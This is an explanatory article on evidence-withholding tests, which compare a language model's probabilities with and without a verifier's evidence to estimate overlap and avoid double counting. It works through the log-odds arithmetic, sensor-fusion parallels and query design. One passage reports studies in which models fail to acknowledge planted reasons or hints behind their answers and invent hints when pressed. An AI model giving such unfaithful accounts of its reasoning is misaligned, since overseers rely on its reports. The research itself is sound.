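# Evidence-withholding tests for overlap between a language model's report and a verifier's data

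## The double-counting problem and the idea of withholding evidence

An evidence-withholding test measures how much of a particular piece of evidence a language model's answer already takes into account. The tester asks the model for a probability without showing it the evidence, asks again with the evidence included, and compares the two answers. The test is meant to prevent double counting, which is the error of treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent and so letting it move a conclusion twice.

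Suppose a reviewer on a hospital's drugs committee has read the report of a trial in which a new drug did well. She also asks a language model how likely it is that the drug works, and it answers 67%. She can't tell from the number alone what evidence it rests on. If it rests on the drug's chemistry and the record of similar compounds, it gives her a second reason to approve the drug, in addition to the trial. But if it rests mostly on the trial, treating it as a second reason would count much of the same evidence twice.

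The *verifier*, here the reviewer, is the person or system that has its own evidence on a question and must combine it with what the model says. The *report* is the probability the model states. The *overlap* is the part of the verifier's evidence that the report already reflects.

Medical statisticians dealt with double counting long before language models. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier trials) of drugs for chronic lung disease that included one trial twice, once directly and once within a publication that pooled two trials. A model's report can likewise repeat data that the verifier already has. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured the effect of duplicates for ondansetron, a drug against vomiting after surgery. Based on the original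 reports alone, doctors had to treat 6.4 patients to prevent one from vomiting. Including the duplicates lowered that number to 4.9, which overstated the drug's efficacy by 23%. Some of the overstatement came from selection, since researchers had more often republished the trials with larger effects. None of the duplicates carried a clear cross-reference, and four pairs of identical trials had no author in common, so the team had to compare data and write to authors to find them. A verifier who receives only a figure such as 67% has even less information for detecting overlap.

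### Odds, log-odds and evidence strength

A little arithmetic shows how large the error is. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 67% corresponds to odds of 2 and 20% to odds of 1/4. Suppose that a trial of this design comes out favourable 80% of the time when a drug works and 10% of the time when it does not. A favourable result is then eight times as probable if the drug works, so it should multiply the odds that the drug works by 8. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. Somebody who gave the drug a 20% chance of working before the trial should move from odds of 1/4 to odds of 2, which is 67%.

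*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + ln [P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)]

The last term is the *evidence strength*, how far the evidence alone should move the log-odds. For the trial it is ln 8, or 2.08, so the step from 20% to 67% is −1.39 + 2.08 = 0.69 in log-odds. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls this quantity the weight of evidence. He and Alan Turing measured it in decibans during their wartime codebreaking. One deciban is a change of 0.1 in the base-10 log-odds, so the trial's evidence strength is about 9 decibans.

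| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 94% | 16 | 2.77 |

Percentage points would be a poor substitute for log-odds. Good notes that a rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to 100% are both 25 points, although the second ends in certainty, and that adding 25 points to 90% is impossible. On the log-odds scale, the first rise is 1.10 and the second is infinite.

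Pieces of evidence add on this scale if they are independent, meaning that once somebody knows whether the drug works, learning one result does not help them predict the other. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, starts from even odds and brings in three clues with likelihood ratios of 1/2, 4 and 2. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, which add up to 1.39. That corresponds to odds of four to one, or a probability of 80%.

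*The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) gives a more general rule for pieces of evidence that are not independent. Their combined strength is the strength of the first plus the strength of the second *given the first*. If the second piece only repeats the first, then given the first it is certain to appear whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its strength is zero. Good gives the example of jurors, who should not treat the fact that the accused is on trial as evidence against him, because the reasons for trying him overlap with the evidence they are about to hear.

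If the model's 67% does not draw on the trial at all, the reviewer should add 2.08 to 0.69 and conclude 94%. If the 67% already takes full account of the trial, she should stay at 67%. Adding the trial again would lead her to put the chance of failure at one in seventeen when it is one in three.

The gap is wider for rare conditions. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy people. One positive flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI system mainly summarises the X-ray the doctor has just read, its flag adds almost nothing, and the probability stays close to 6.5%. These figures are calculated rather than drawn from patient data, but they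 show how much the probability can depend on whether the flags rest on separate evidence, which neither flag reveals. People are often bad at allowing for this, although Strueder and Windschitl found in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* that they do adjust when the difference between shared and separate evidence is obvious enough.

Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI system's information that the human already has. The verifier instead needs to know the share of her own evidence that the model's report already reflects, and the two can differ widely. If a model draws on a hundred clues, including all five of the verifier's, the overlap is 5% by their definition, but the verifier has no new evidence to add.

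Overlap also comes in degrees. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to. The number is 3 when the reports err independently, 1.70 when the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and 1 when the reports are copies. Their paper is about models that combine several texts, which is a different task from the reviewer's, but the same arithmetic applies. They also told two leading models to count each source only once in cases where the reports were independent, and the models' answers moved further from the mathematically correct probability. A verifier who always discounts the model's report would make the same kind of mistake, which is a good reason to measure the overlap.

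### How the evidence can reach the model

A language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. The calculation uses the *prompt* and the model's *weights*. The prompt is all the text the program receives with a given request, including the question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the operator. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the program turns a prompt into an answer.

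The weights get most of their content in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting an enormous body of text from websites, books and journals. In shorter stages that follow, developers train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. The weights then ordinarily stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. A particular trial report may have no effect on the weights, or enough for the model to reproduce whole passages, but the weights are not a library that anybody could search for the report. The *training cutoff* is the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contains no material.

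The reviewer's trial can therefore get into the report by three routes, the most obvious of which is the prompt. She may have pasted in the abstract, or a colleague may have discussed the trial earlier in the same conversation. Some products save notes from past sessions and insert them into new prompts. The wording of the question can also reveal the result, as in "given the encouraging new data, how likely is it that this drug works?"

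The second route is a search or retrieval tool. Many systems search the web or a store of documents before they answer and add what they find to the prompt. The trial can enter the prompt this way even if nobody supplied it, and it can appear several times, as a journal abstract, a company's press release and a news story all based on the same patients. Shao and colleagues list retrieval among the settings where shared sources can lead to double counting.

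The third route is the training data. If the trial appeared before the cutoff, the weights may carry some trace of it. *Exposure* includes not only the trial report but also any conference abstract, news item or forum thread about the result. A report published after the cutoff is therefore not necessarily new to the model, because its main finding may have circulated for a year beforehand.

The verifier has more control over some routes than others. She can read the prompt and delete the trial from it. She can also switch off the search tool, or at least inspect what it fetched, if the provider allows that. But she cannot edit the weights, so a model that was exposed to the trial in training may keep using it even after she removes it from the prompt. The withholding test therefore fails for this route.

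### Asking twice

In the basic design, the verifier asks the model the same question twice, once without her evidence in the prompt (the *withheld query*) and once with it (the *supplied query*). Everything else should stay fixed, including the model version, the wording and the tools. Each query should start a new conversation so that the evidence does not carry over from one to the other. The *shift* is the log-odds of the supplied answer minus the log-odds of the withheld answer.

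Suppose the reviewer gets 67% on the withheld query. If the supplied query gives 94%, the shift is 2.08, the full strength of the trial, and the withheld answer apparently contained none of it. If the supplied query also gives 67%, the shift is zero, and either the withheld answer already contained the trial or the trial had no effect on the model for some other reason. If it gives 85%, the shift is 1.04, half the trial's strength. Comparing the shift with the evidence strength gives an estimate of the *absorbed share*, the fraction of the evidence that the withheld answer already reflected.

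Nobody seems to have published a study of the whole procedure under this name, so most of the evidence about it comes from related work. In the closest study, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in this cell line". They asked for a probability with no experimental results in the prompt, then with one result, and so on up to sixteen, and measured the change in log-odds at each step. They started with no results because a stated probability alone does not show whether the model used the evidence or fell back on what it had before. They wanted to know how well models weigh new results. A verifier can use the same subtraction to infer what was in the answer before the results arrived, but their experiment did not test that inference.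 *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the same change for any two competing answers to a question, and its definition reduces to the shift when the answers are "works" and "does not work".

Asking the model what it relied on would be much simpler, but its replies are not dependable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a reason for leaving an obvious name off a list in the reasoning text of three open models, then asked why the name was missing. Depending on the model, the replies acknowledged an outlandish reason in 1 to 18% of cases and a plausible one in 14 to 71%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with hints and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only 28.6% of their answer text. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that models admit to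 noticing hints when asked directly, but that forcing them to report hints also produces reports of hints that were never there.

The two queries measure only how much of one item a report reflects, not whether the report is true. If a model fully absorbs a fraudulent trial, its report will overlap completely with the reviewer's evidence and be wrong for the same reason that she is. A report with no overlap may be a careful judgement from other sources or close to a guess. In the experiments of Igoe and colleagues, more evidence raised every model's confidence in the correct answer, but the probabilities from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored no better, within statistical error, than always forecasting 50%. A result for one trial also does not show how much the report reflects the next item in the reviewer's folder. For instance, a treatment guideline that cites the trial has its own overlap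 with the report and also overlaps with the trial.

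## How two probabilities become an estimate of overlap

If a model reasons exactly as probability theory requires, the shift between its withheld and supplied answers measures the strength the verifier's evidence adds to everything else the model draws on. If the shift is smaller than the strength of the evidence by itself, the withheld answer already reflected some of that evidence.

### What the shift measures

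Call the hypothesis that the drug works H and the reviewer's trial result E. M stands for everything behind the model's withheld answer, such as the success rate of similar drugs and any traces of earlier studies in the weights. An ideal model's withheld answer is P(H | M), the probability of H given M, and its supplied answer is P(H | M, E). Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds of H given M and E = odds of H given M × P(E | H, M) / P(E | not-H, M)

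The fraction is the trial's likelihood ratio for somebody who already has M. Taking logarithms and subtracting the withheld log-odds from both sides gives

shift = ln [P(E | H, M) / P(E | not-H, M)]

The evidence strength, which is the reviewer's own figure for the trial, is the same expression without M.

Good has a place for background information in his notation for weight of evidence, and in his terms the shift is the weight of the trial with M as the background. If M has no bearing on how telling the trial is, the shift equals the evidence strength. If M already contains the trial result, the trial only repeats what the model has, and the shift is 0. The absorbed share, the fraction of the trial that the withheld answer already reflected, is therefore

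absorbed share = 1 − shift / evidence strength

### Two worked cases

Suppose the committee next considers another drug, which had a smaller trial. Trials of this design come out favourable 60% of the time when a drug works and 15% of the time when it does not, so a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and an evidence strength of ln 4 = 1.386. Half of the drugs that reach this stage work, so the prior odds are even. Apart from the trial, the model has chemical and other evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.

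| | The trial is new to the model | The model has already absorbed the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answer | odds 3, 75%, log-odds 1.099 | odds 12, 92.3%, log-odds 2.485 |
| Supplied answer | odds 12, 92.3%, log-odds 2.485 | odds 12, 92.3%, log-odds 2.485 |
| Shift | 1.386 | 0 |
| Absorbed share | 0 | 1 |
| Withheld answer plus the full trial | odds 12, 92.3% (right) | odds 48, 98.0% (wrong) |

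If the trial is new to the model, the model starts from even odds and its other evidence raises them to 3 to 1. Showing it the trial multiplies the odds by 4, which is the trial's full strength. The reviewer would therefore have been right to add the trial herself to the answer the model gave without it.

If the model has already taken the trial into account, its withheld odds are 3 × 4 = 12. An ideal model keeps the same odds when it is shown the same result again. A reviewer who multiplies by 4 again gets odds of 48 and puts the chance of failure at 1 in 49, when it is actually 1 in 13.

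In other cases, 98.0% is correct. A model with much better chemical evidence, worth a likelihood ratio of 12, would also give a withheld answer of 92.3% without having seen the trial. The reviewer should then add the trial and conclude 98.0%. The correct conclusion can therefore differ even when the report and the trial are the same. Only the supplied query distinguishes the two cases, because the model answers 98.0% if the trial is new to it and 92.3% if it is not.

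Working through the arithmetic step by step also guards against people's tendency to double-count redundant evidence. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, asked people to assess the evidence in court cases in several equivalent ways. People double-counted redundant testimony when they had to combine a large body of evidence in their heads, but not when they judged the same evidence in small logical steps.

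Discounting the trial by the absorbed share gives the same result as the supplied answer, because (1 − absorbed share) × evidence strength equals the shift. For an ideal model, then, the supplied answer is already the combined conclusion. The committee can use the share to judge whether to treat the model's withheld report as a second source or only as a repetition of the trial.

### Partial overlap

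The share can fall between 0 and 1 even if the model was never trained on the trial. Suppose the model's weights encode the results of an earlier trial in which the same clinic measured pain with the same badly designed questionnaire. If the questionnaire exaggerated the benefit the first time, it probably did so again. The new trial still adds evidence, but less than a trial from an unrelated clinic would.

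Shao and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. They compared how much each further report from the same source adds, when it agrees with the earlier ones, with what one independent report adds. If the model already has the earlier reports and the verifier holds the second or third, the absorbed share is 1 minus that report's relative contribution.

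| Correlation between the reports' errors | Second report adds | Absorbed share | Third report adds | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.47 | 0.176 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.76 | 0.031 | 0.97 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.3 therefore removes nearly half the value of the second report and most of the value of the third. For measurements with normally distributed errors, Shao and colleagues quote an older rule that *k* sources with correlation ρ are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. For two agreeing sources, the absorbed share is then 2ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.46 at a correlation of 0.3, which is close to the figure for yes-or-no reports.

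These shares hold only when the reports agree. Suppose the model has one favourable report and the verifier has an unfavourable one from the same source. In the symmetrical set-up of Shao and colleagues, the two reports cancel exactly at any correlation below 1, so the unfavourable report has its full strength and its absorbed share is zero. A share that the reviewer measured for one of the clinic's trials therefore doesn't apply to the next trial, even with the same clinic and questionnaire.

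The quality of the evidence the model already has also matters. Schum and Martin consider two witnesses who testify to the same event. If the first is fully credible, the second adds almost nothing, but if the first could not have seen the event, the second's testimony is worth as much as his own credibility allows. Similarly, a model that has retained only an anonymous forum post about the trial should still change its probability a good deal when given the published paper, while a model that has retained the abstract should hardly change it.

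### Shares below zero and above one

M can also make the trial stronger evidence. Schum and Martin call such evidence facilitative. In their example, one witness reports finding the defendant's revolver beside the victim's body in the defendant's apartment, and another reports hearing a shot that seemed to come from the apartment's window. Finding the revolver makes the sound of the shot more incriminating than it would be by itself.

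Suppose the model has information about the drug trial that the reviewer lacks, namely that the staff who assessed the patients didn't know who had received the drug. That might cut the chance of a misleading favourable result from 15% to 5%. The likelihood ratio then rises from 4 to 12, the shift is ln 12 = 2.485, and the absorbed share is 1 − 2.485/1.386 = −0.79. If the reviewer adds the trial using her own ratio of 4, her probability rises from 75% to 92.3%. The correct probability is 97.3% (odds of 36), so this time she has given the trial too little weight.

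A share above one means that M reverses the trial's meaning. For example, the model might have a notice, which the reviewer missed, that the trial's pharmacy had swapped the drug and placebo labels. A result in favour of the "drug" group then actually favours the placebo. Such a result might occur 5% of the time if the drug works and 15% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1/3, the shift is −1.099, and the share is 1.79. The supplied answer drops from 75% to 50%, so the reviewer would be badly wrong to count the trial as evidence for the drug.

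A share outside the range from 0 to 1 may also come from a model that handles the evidence badly, so the reviewer should look for a fact that would explain the share before she accepts it. A share near zero doesn't rule out overlap. Overlap reduces the shift and facilitation increases it, so a model with some of each may show a shift close to the trial's full strength.

### When the evidence was already in the prompt

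So far the reviewer has started from a withheld answer. Often she will have a supplied one instead, for instance because a colleague pasted the trial into the conversation and forwarded the result. If the forwarded report is 92.3%, she should not add the trial again, because the model has already seen it. She can keep the report, or subtract the shift to recover the withheld answer and then decide how much of the trial to add.

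The shift is the right amount to subtract because it is what the trial contributed when it was added to the prompt. Suppose the model answers 75% with the trial withheld and 85.7% with it supplied, so the odds rise from 3 to 6. The shift is ln 2 = 0.693, half the trial's strength, and subtracting it returns the reviewer to 75%. If she subtracted the full strength of 1.386 instead, she would get odds of 6/4 = 1.5, or 60%, which is lower than the model's answer before the favourable trial was added to its prompt. She would be discarding some of the model's chemical evidence, which she has no reason to do.

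How much to add back depends on why the shift was small. If the answer the model gave without the trial already reflected half of the trial's strength, she should add back only 0.693, which restores 85.7%. If the trial was new to the model and it gave the trial too little weight, she should add her own figure of 1.386 and conclude 92.3%. The model's two answers are the same in both situations, so she can't tell from them which one applies. A model can also make the reverse error and count evidence again that it had already absorbed, which can mislead her in the other direction.

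To subtract the shift, she also has to run the withheld query on the same model. If she can't, the safe course is to add nothing.

### Subtracting common information once

Engineers dealt with the same double-counting problem in networks of radar stations and robots, where each one tracks a target with its own sensors and exchanges estimates with the others. Liggins, Chong and colleagues (1997), in *Distributed Fusion Architectures and Algorithms for Target Tracking*, describe how repeating a single sighting can raise confidence in it. One station sends a sighting with medium confidence to two others, and both pass it on to a fourth. If the fourth station treats the two messages as separate sightings, it raises its confidence to high. The remedy is to multiply the two incoming estimates and divide once by the estimate based on the information they share.

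Durrant-Whyte (2001), in *Multi Sensor Data Fusion*, derives this rule from Bayes' theorem. He splits the combined data into what only one station has, what only the other has, and what both have, and assumes that errors in separate measurements are independent. On the log-odds scale the rule becomes

combined log-odds = reviewer's log-odds + model's log-odds − log-odds from shared information

If the model has already absorbed the trial, the reviewer's log-odds are 1.386, the model's are 2.485 and the shared trial accounts for 1.386. Adding the reviewer's and model's log-odds counts the trial twice, so its 1.386 is subtracted once. The total is 1.386 + 2.485 − 1.386 = 2.485, or 92.3%, as before. If the trial is new to the model, the only shared information is the even starting odds, which have log-odds of zero, and the total is again 1.386 + 1.099 = 2.485.

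The starting odds matter more when they are not even. Suppose only one drug in five works, so the starting odds are 1/4. The trial raises the reviewer's odds to 1, and the chemical evidence raises the model's odds to 3/4. Multiplying the two gives 3/4, but the correct odds are 1/4 × 4 × 3 = 3, or a probability of 75%. Both figures include the starting odds, so dividing the product by 1/4 once corrects it. The reviewer avoids this error if she adds the trial's evidence strength to the model's log-odds instead of her own final log-odds.

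A station in a sensor network can run a *channel filter*, a running record of the information that has already crossed its link to a particular neighbour. Before it transmits, it subtracts the recorded information and sends only what is new, which the neighbour can then simply add. *Data Fusion in Decentralized Sensor Networks* (Grime and Durrant-Whyte, 1994) describes an algorithm for networks in which no station knows the overall layout, and local processing gives the same result as sending all the data to one centre.

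The record is complete only if a single path connects each pair of stations. If the network has loops, the same information can reach a station by more than one route, and Durrant-Whyte notes that the station then generally can't tell from its own data what information it shares with a neighbour. Dagan and Ahmed (2021), in *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion*, mention tracking the pedigree of every piece of data as another exact solution, but this can become impractical in large networks.

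The reviewer has a record of what is in her prompt, but no record that she can consult of what is in the training data. She has to estimate the shared amount from the model's behaviour, by subtracting the shift from the evidence strength. The result is 1.386 if the model has already absorbed the trial, 0.693 if it had absorbed half of it, and 0 if the trial is new. Engineers also have deliberately cautious rules for overlap that they can't measure, and these are relevant to combining a report with the evidence after a test.

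### What the estimate assumes

The derivation assumes that the model is *coherent*, meaning that its two answers come from one consistent set of probabilities. Without coherence, the shift no longer measures the trial's remaining strength. The derivation also requires M to be the same in both queries. A long trial report in the prompt may lead the model to use facts it did not use when answering the bare question, and the shift then includes their effect.

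Shao and colleagues tested how well models combine evidence under very favourable conditions, with prompts that stated the starting probability, the reliability of each report and the correlation between reports from the same source. Without any special instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right. When the correlation was 0.3, for example, they counted three agreeing reports as 1.700 and 1.702 independent ones, and the exact value is 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted, counting three independent reports as 3.9. GPT-6 Luna moved only about 28% as far from the starting probability as it should have.

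Shao and colleagues did not run withheld and supplied queries, but their figures suggest how large the error could be. If GPT-6 Luna reacted in the same way to a trial that was entirely new to it, the reviewer would calculate an absorbed share of 0.72. With Claude Haiku 5.5, she would calculate −0.30. The correct share is zero in both cases. It is encouraging that the two stronger models succeeded, but a hospital trial does not state its likelihoods in the text, and Igoe and colleagues found much weaker performance on real laboratory results.

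Good suggests a way for people to check their own judgements that also suits a model. A person judges the odds after both pieces of evidence directly, then judges them again by multiplying the odds after the first piece by the factor for the second, given the first. The two results should be equal. For a model, the reviewer could ask how probable the trial result would be if the drug works and if it does not, then compare the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities with the shift. A large gap means the model's answers are inconsistent, though agreement doesn't prove they are right.

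The model must also use the same likelihoods as the verifier. If its answers imply that such trials mislead 30% of the time rather than 15%, the likelihood ratio is 2 instead of 4, and a trial that is new to the model will appear half absorbed. Even if the model is right about the 30%, the low shift would not be evidence of overlap. The same problem arises if "works" means relief from pain to the reviewer and a longer life to the model, because a trial can be strong evidence for the first and weak evidence for the second.

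A less obvious mismatch comes from the difference between an event and testimony about it, which Schum and Martin say has caused "no end of difficulties" in earlier research. The reviewer has read the trial in a journal, but the model gets a passage that somebody typed into a prompt. Suppose the model answers as if such a passage would always appear with a favourable result and would have a 20% chance of appearing without one. The probability of the passage is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68 if the drug works and 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.32 if it does not. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.1, so the reviewer would calculate an absorbed share of 0.46, even though the model has only discounted the trial as unverified.

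The reviewer's estimate of the evidence strength may also be wrong. According to Good, one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest difference in weight of evidence that people can perceive. A factor of 4 is about 6 decibans and a factor of 2 is about 3. If the shift is 3 decibans and the evidence strength is 6 decibans, the share is 0.50, and an error of one deciban in the strength changes it to 0.40 or 0.57. The same error matters much more when the evidence is weak. If the shift is 1 deciban and the strength is 2 decibans, the share is again 0.50, but the error changes it to 0 or 0.67. The test is therefore most useful for evidence that should change the conclusion a lot.

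A theorem that Good credits to Turing offers one check on the reviewer's estimate. If a hypothesis is false, the factors in its favour must average 1 over all the results the experiment could have produced. Suppose she says that a favourable trial multiplies the odds by 4 and an unfavourable one halves them. The average is 1 only if favourable results occur one time in seven when the drug does not work. If she believes they occur one time in three, at least one of her factors is wrong.

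An error in the evidence strength cancels if the reviewer uses the share only to discount the same trial in the same report, because the trial's discounted strength equals the shift whatever strength she assumed. The error remains if she compares the shares of two different trials, or reads a share of 0.5 as a sign that the model's training data contained the result.

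## Asking with and without the evidence

Estimating overlap requires two probabilities that differ only because of the evidence. A model's answer also changes with the wording of the question, the rest of the prompt and chance, so most of the work is keeping these constant or measuring their effects.

### The two queries

For the drug with the smaller trial, the reviewer could proceed like this:

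1. She writes the question. "Does the drug work?" leaves too much open, while "Does the drug reduce pain after eight weeks more than a placebo does?" has one meaning. It should be the meaning she had in mind when she put the trial's evidence strength at 1.386, and the wording should not hint at the result. She also writes down the 1.386 before she sees any answers, so that they can't influence it.
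2. She notes the exact model version and switches off web search, document retrieval and any memory of past sessions.
3. She opens a new session and asks for the probability without mentioning the trial. The reply is the withheld answer.
4. She opens another new session and sends the same prompt with the trial added. The reply is the supplied answer.
5. She repeats both queries several times, with several wordings, and runs the control queries described below.
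6. She converts every answer to log-odds, subtracts withheld from supplied for each wording, and averages the differences.

If she added the trial to the first conversation instead of opening a new one, the model's second answer would depend on its first answer as well as on the trial. The addition must also contain only the trial, without even an introduction such as "here is some important new data". Any date in the prompt must stay the same, and so must the setting that controls whether the model reasons at length before it answers. Alternating the withheld and supplied runs also helps, because any change the provider makes to the service during the day would then affect both sets of answers about equally.

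### Reading the probability

Asking for a number is the simplest way to get a probability, and it works with any model, but the numbers are coarse. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, had models rate likelihood from 1 to 10, and they report that models often default to cautious or generic values. If 8 stands for 80% and 9 for 90%, one step is 0.81 in log-odds, more than half the strength of the reviewer's trial, so a smaller shift might not show. Whole percentages are better, but they are also coarse near the end of the scale, where the step from 98% to 99% is 0.70. An answer of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the reviewer needs a rule for such answers before she starts.

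Token probabilities, which a model calculates for every possible next word or word fragment (token) before it picks one, give a finer measure. If the prompt calls for "Yes" or "No", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, the reading is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other ways of starting the reply, and if this share is large, the reading means little. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disregarded readings in which the permitted answers had a combined probability below 0.3. Providers of commercial models don't always disclose token probabilities. If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it has just written. Reading the wrong tokens is another easy mistake. Yuan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, which measures how sure the model was of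 its own words, not how likely it considered the event.

The third option is to collect many yes-or-no answers and count them. This needs no special access and includes the variation between chains of reasoning, but a precise estimate takes a lot of answers. With 100 answers to each query and true frequencies of 75% and 92.3%, the 95% interval for the shift runs from about 0.5 to 2.2. Counting also fails if the model nearly always gives whichever answer it finds more likely, because both frequencies then come out near 100%. Li and colleagues found an extreme case in Gemma-3-27B. When the model was asked to continue a series of coin tosses, it gave heads a median probability near zero, although between a quarter and three quarters of the earlier tosses were heads.

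These readings can lead to different conclusions about whether the evidence had any effect. Li and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B the results of 64 coin tosses and varied the share of heads. The probability it gave to heads as the next token followed that share with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean that it followed exactly. When they asked the same model how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the slope was 0.02. A tester who used only this question would have concluded that the model had ignored the tosses. The gap was smaller in larger models, and Qwen3.8-27B's answers to the same question followed the share of heads with a slope of 0.97.

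*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared all three methods. Correct evidence raised confidence under each. When the passage instead described someone guessing the right answer, confidence rose marginally as measured by token probabilities and sampled answers, but not significantly as measured by stated numbers. The reviewer should therefore choose one method in advance and use it for every query. Stated percentages over many runs are a reasonable default, with token probabilities as a check where the provider discloses them.

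### Control queries

Adding a trial report makes the prompt longer, which can change the model's answer even if the text has no bearing on the question. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by pairing questions with passages that belonged to other questions. On a set of school science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell from 0.851 with no passage to 0.714 with an irrelevant one, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.925 to 0.861. But GPT-3.5's confidence on arithmetic problems rose slightly, from 0.740 to 0.765. These changes are large enough to matter, though they don't translate directly into shifts for a fixed hypothesis because they measure confidence in whatever answer the model chose.

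The reviewer can therefore run another query in which irrelevant text of the same length replaces the trial. Suppose the trial raises the log-odds by 0.7, which suggests an absorbed share of 0.50, but the irrelevant text lowers them by 0.3. If the extra length has the same effect in both cases, the trial's own contribution is 1.0 and the share is only 0.28. A report on a similar drug would be a poor choice of irrelevant text because it might give the model information about this one. Li and colleagues used a short description of a town library. In one experiment, they altered the internal activity of two models to make them predict more or fewer heads. The change survived the library passage but mostly disappeared after sixteen new coin tosses, so the tosses, rather than the added length, had removed most of it.

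A second control moves the trial to another place in the prompt, for example from before the question to after it. Li and colleagues found that layout alone could keep a model from using evidence. When 16 new tosses followed 64 old ones on the same line, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss did not change, and the predictions of two other models hardly changed. A trial at the end of a long paragraph about earlier studies could have a small effect for the same reason, and the reviewer would mistake this for overlap.

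She should also ask the question in several equivalent wordings. One can ask for the probability that the drug does not reduce pain, which she then subtracts from 100%. This exposes a model that tends to answer "yes" or give high numbers whatever the question. Rewording the trial report is a test with a different purpose.

### The noise floor and an interval for the shift

The following numbers are invented. The reviewer writes six versions of her question and asks the model each one without the trial, with irrelevant text, and with the trial. Each percentage is an average of ten runs, calculated in log-odds.

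| Wording | Withheld | Irrelevant text | Supplied | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 68% | 85% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 74% | 88% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 65% | 68% | 80% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 72% | 70% | 90% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 78% | 75% | 86% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 70% | 72% | 82% | 0.67 |

The *noise floor* is the typical difference between two answers when nothing relevant has changed. Li and colleagues define it as the average absolute difference between answers to different wordings of the same query. For the six withheld answers, it is 0.27 in log-odds. If one wording is used without the trial and another with it, a shift of that size could come from the change in wording alone.

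The average shift in the table is 0.84, about three times the noise floor. The standard deviation of the six shifts is 0.24, so the standard error of their average is 0.24/√6, or 0.10. With six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, which gives an interval from 0.58 to 1.09. Given the trial's strength of 1.386, the absorbed share is 0.40, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.58. The irrelevant text changed the log-odds by −0.03 on average, with an interval that includes zero, so there is no reason to correct for it.

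With only one wording, the reviewer could have reached very different conclusions, since wording 4 alone gives a share of 0.10 and wording 5 gives 0.60. Running wording 5 a thousand times would not have helped, because it would only have measured the share for that wording more precisely. Using more wordings does help, although halving the interval takes about four times as many. It also helps to subtract within each wording, because some wordings get higher answers both with and without the trial, and the subtraction removes that difference. If she had treated the two columns as unrelated sets of answers, the standard error would have been 0.15.

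Li and colleagues obtain their intervals by *bootstrapping*, which needs fewer assumptions about how the values are distributed. They draw a new set of cases at random from the ones they have, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They draw whole test cases, each with its wording, rather than single runs. The reviewer should likewise redraw wordings.

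None of this accounts for an error in the trial's evidence strength of 1.386, or for a model that handles the trial badly under every wording. Both noise and an error in the evidence strength distort the estimate of the absorbed share more when the evidence is weak. If the trial's strength were 0.5, an interval of the same width would leave the absorbed share uncertain by about 0.5 in either direction.

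### Persuasion and susceptibility

Researchers compared models' answers with and without a piece of text before the method was used to measure overlap. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) studied when a model follows the text in its prompt and when it relies on what it learned in training. They expected the text to have less influence on questions about people and places that appear often in the training data.

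They defined two scores. The *persuasion score* belongs to a particular piece of text, which they call a context, and measures how much it changes the model's answers to a particular question:

persuasion score = sum over all answers *a* of P(*a* | context, question) × ln [P(*a* | context, question) / P(*a* | question)]

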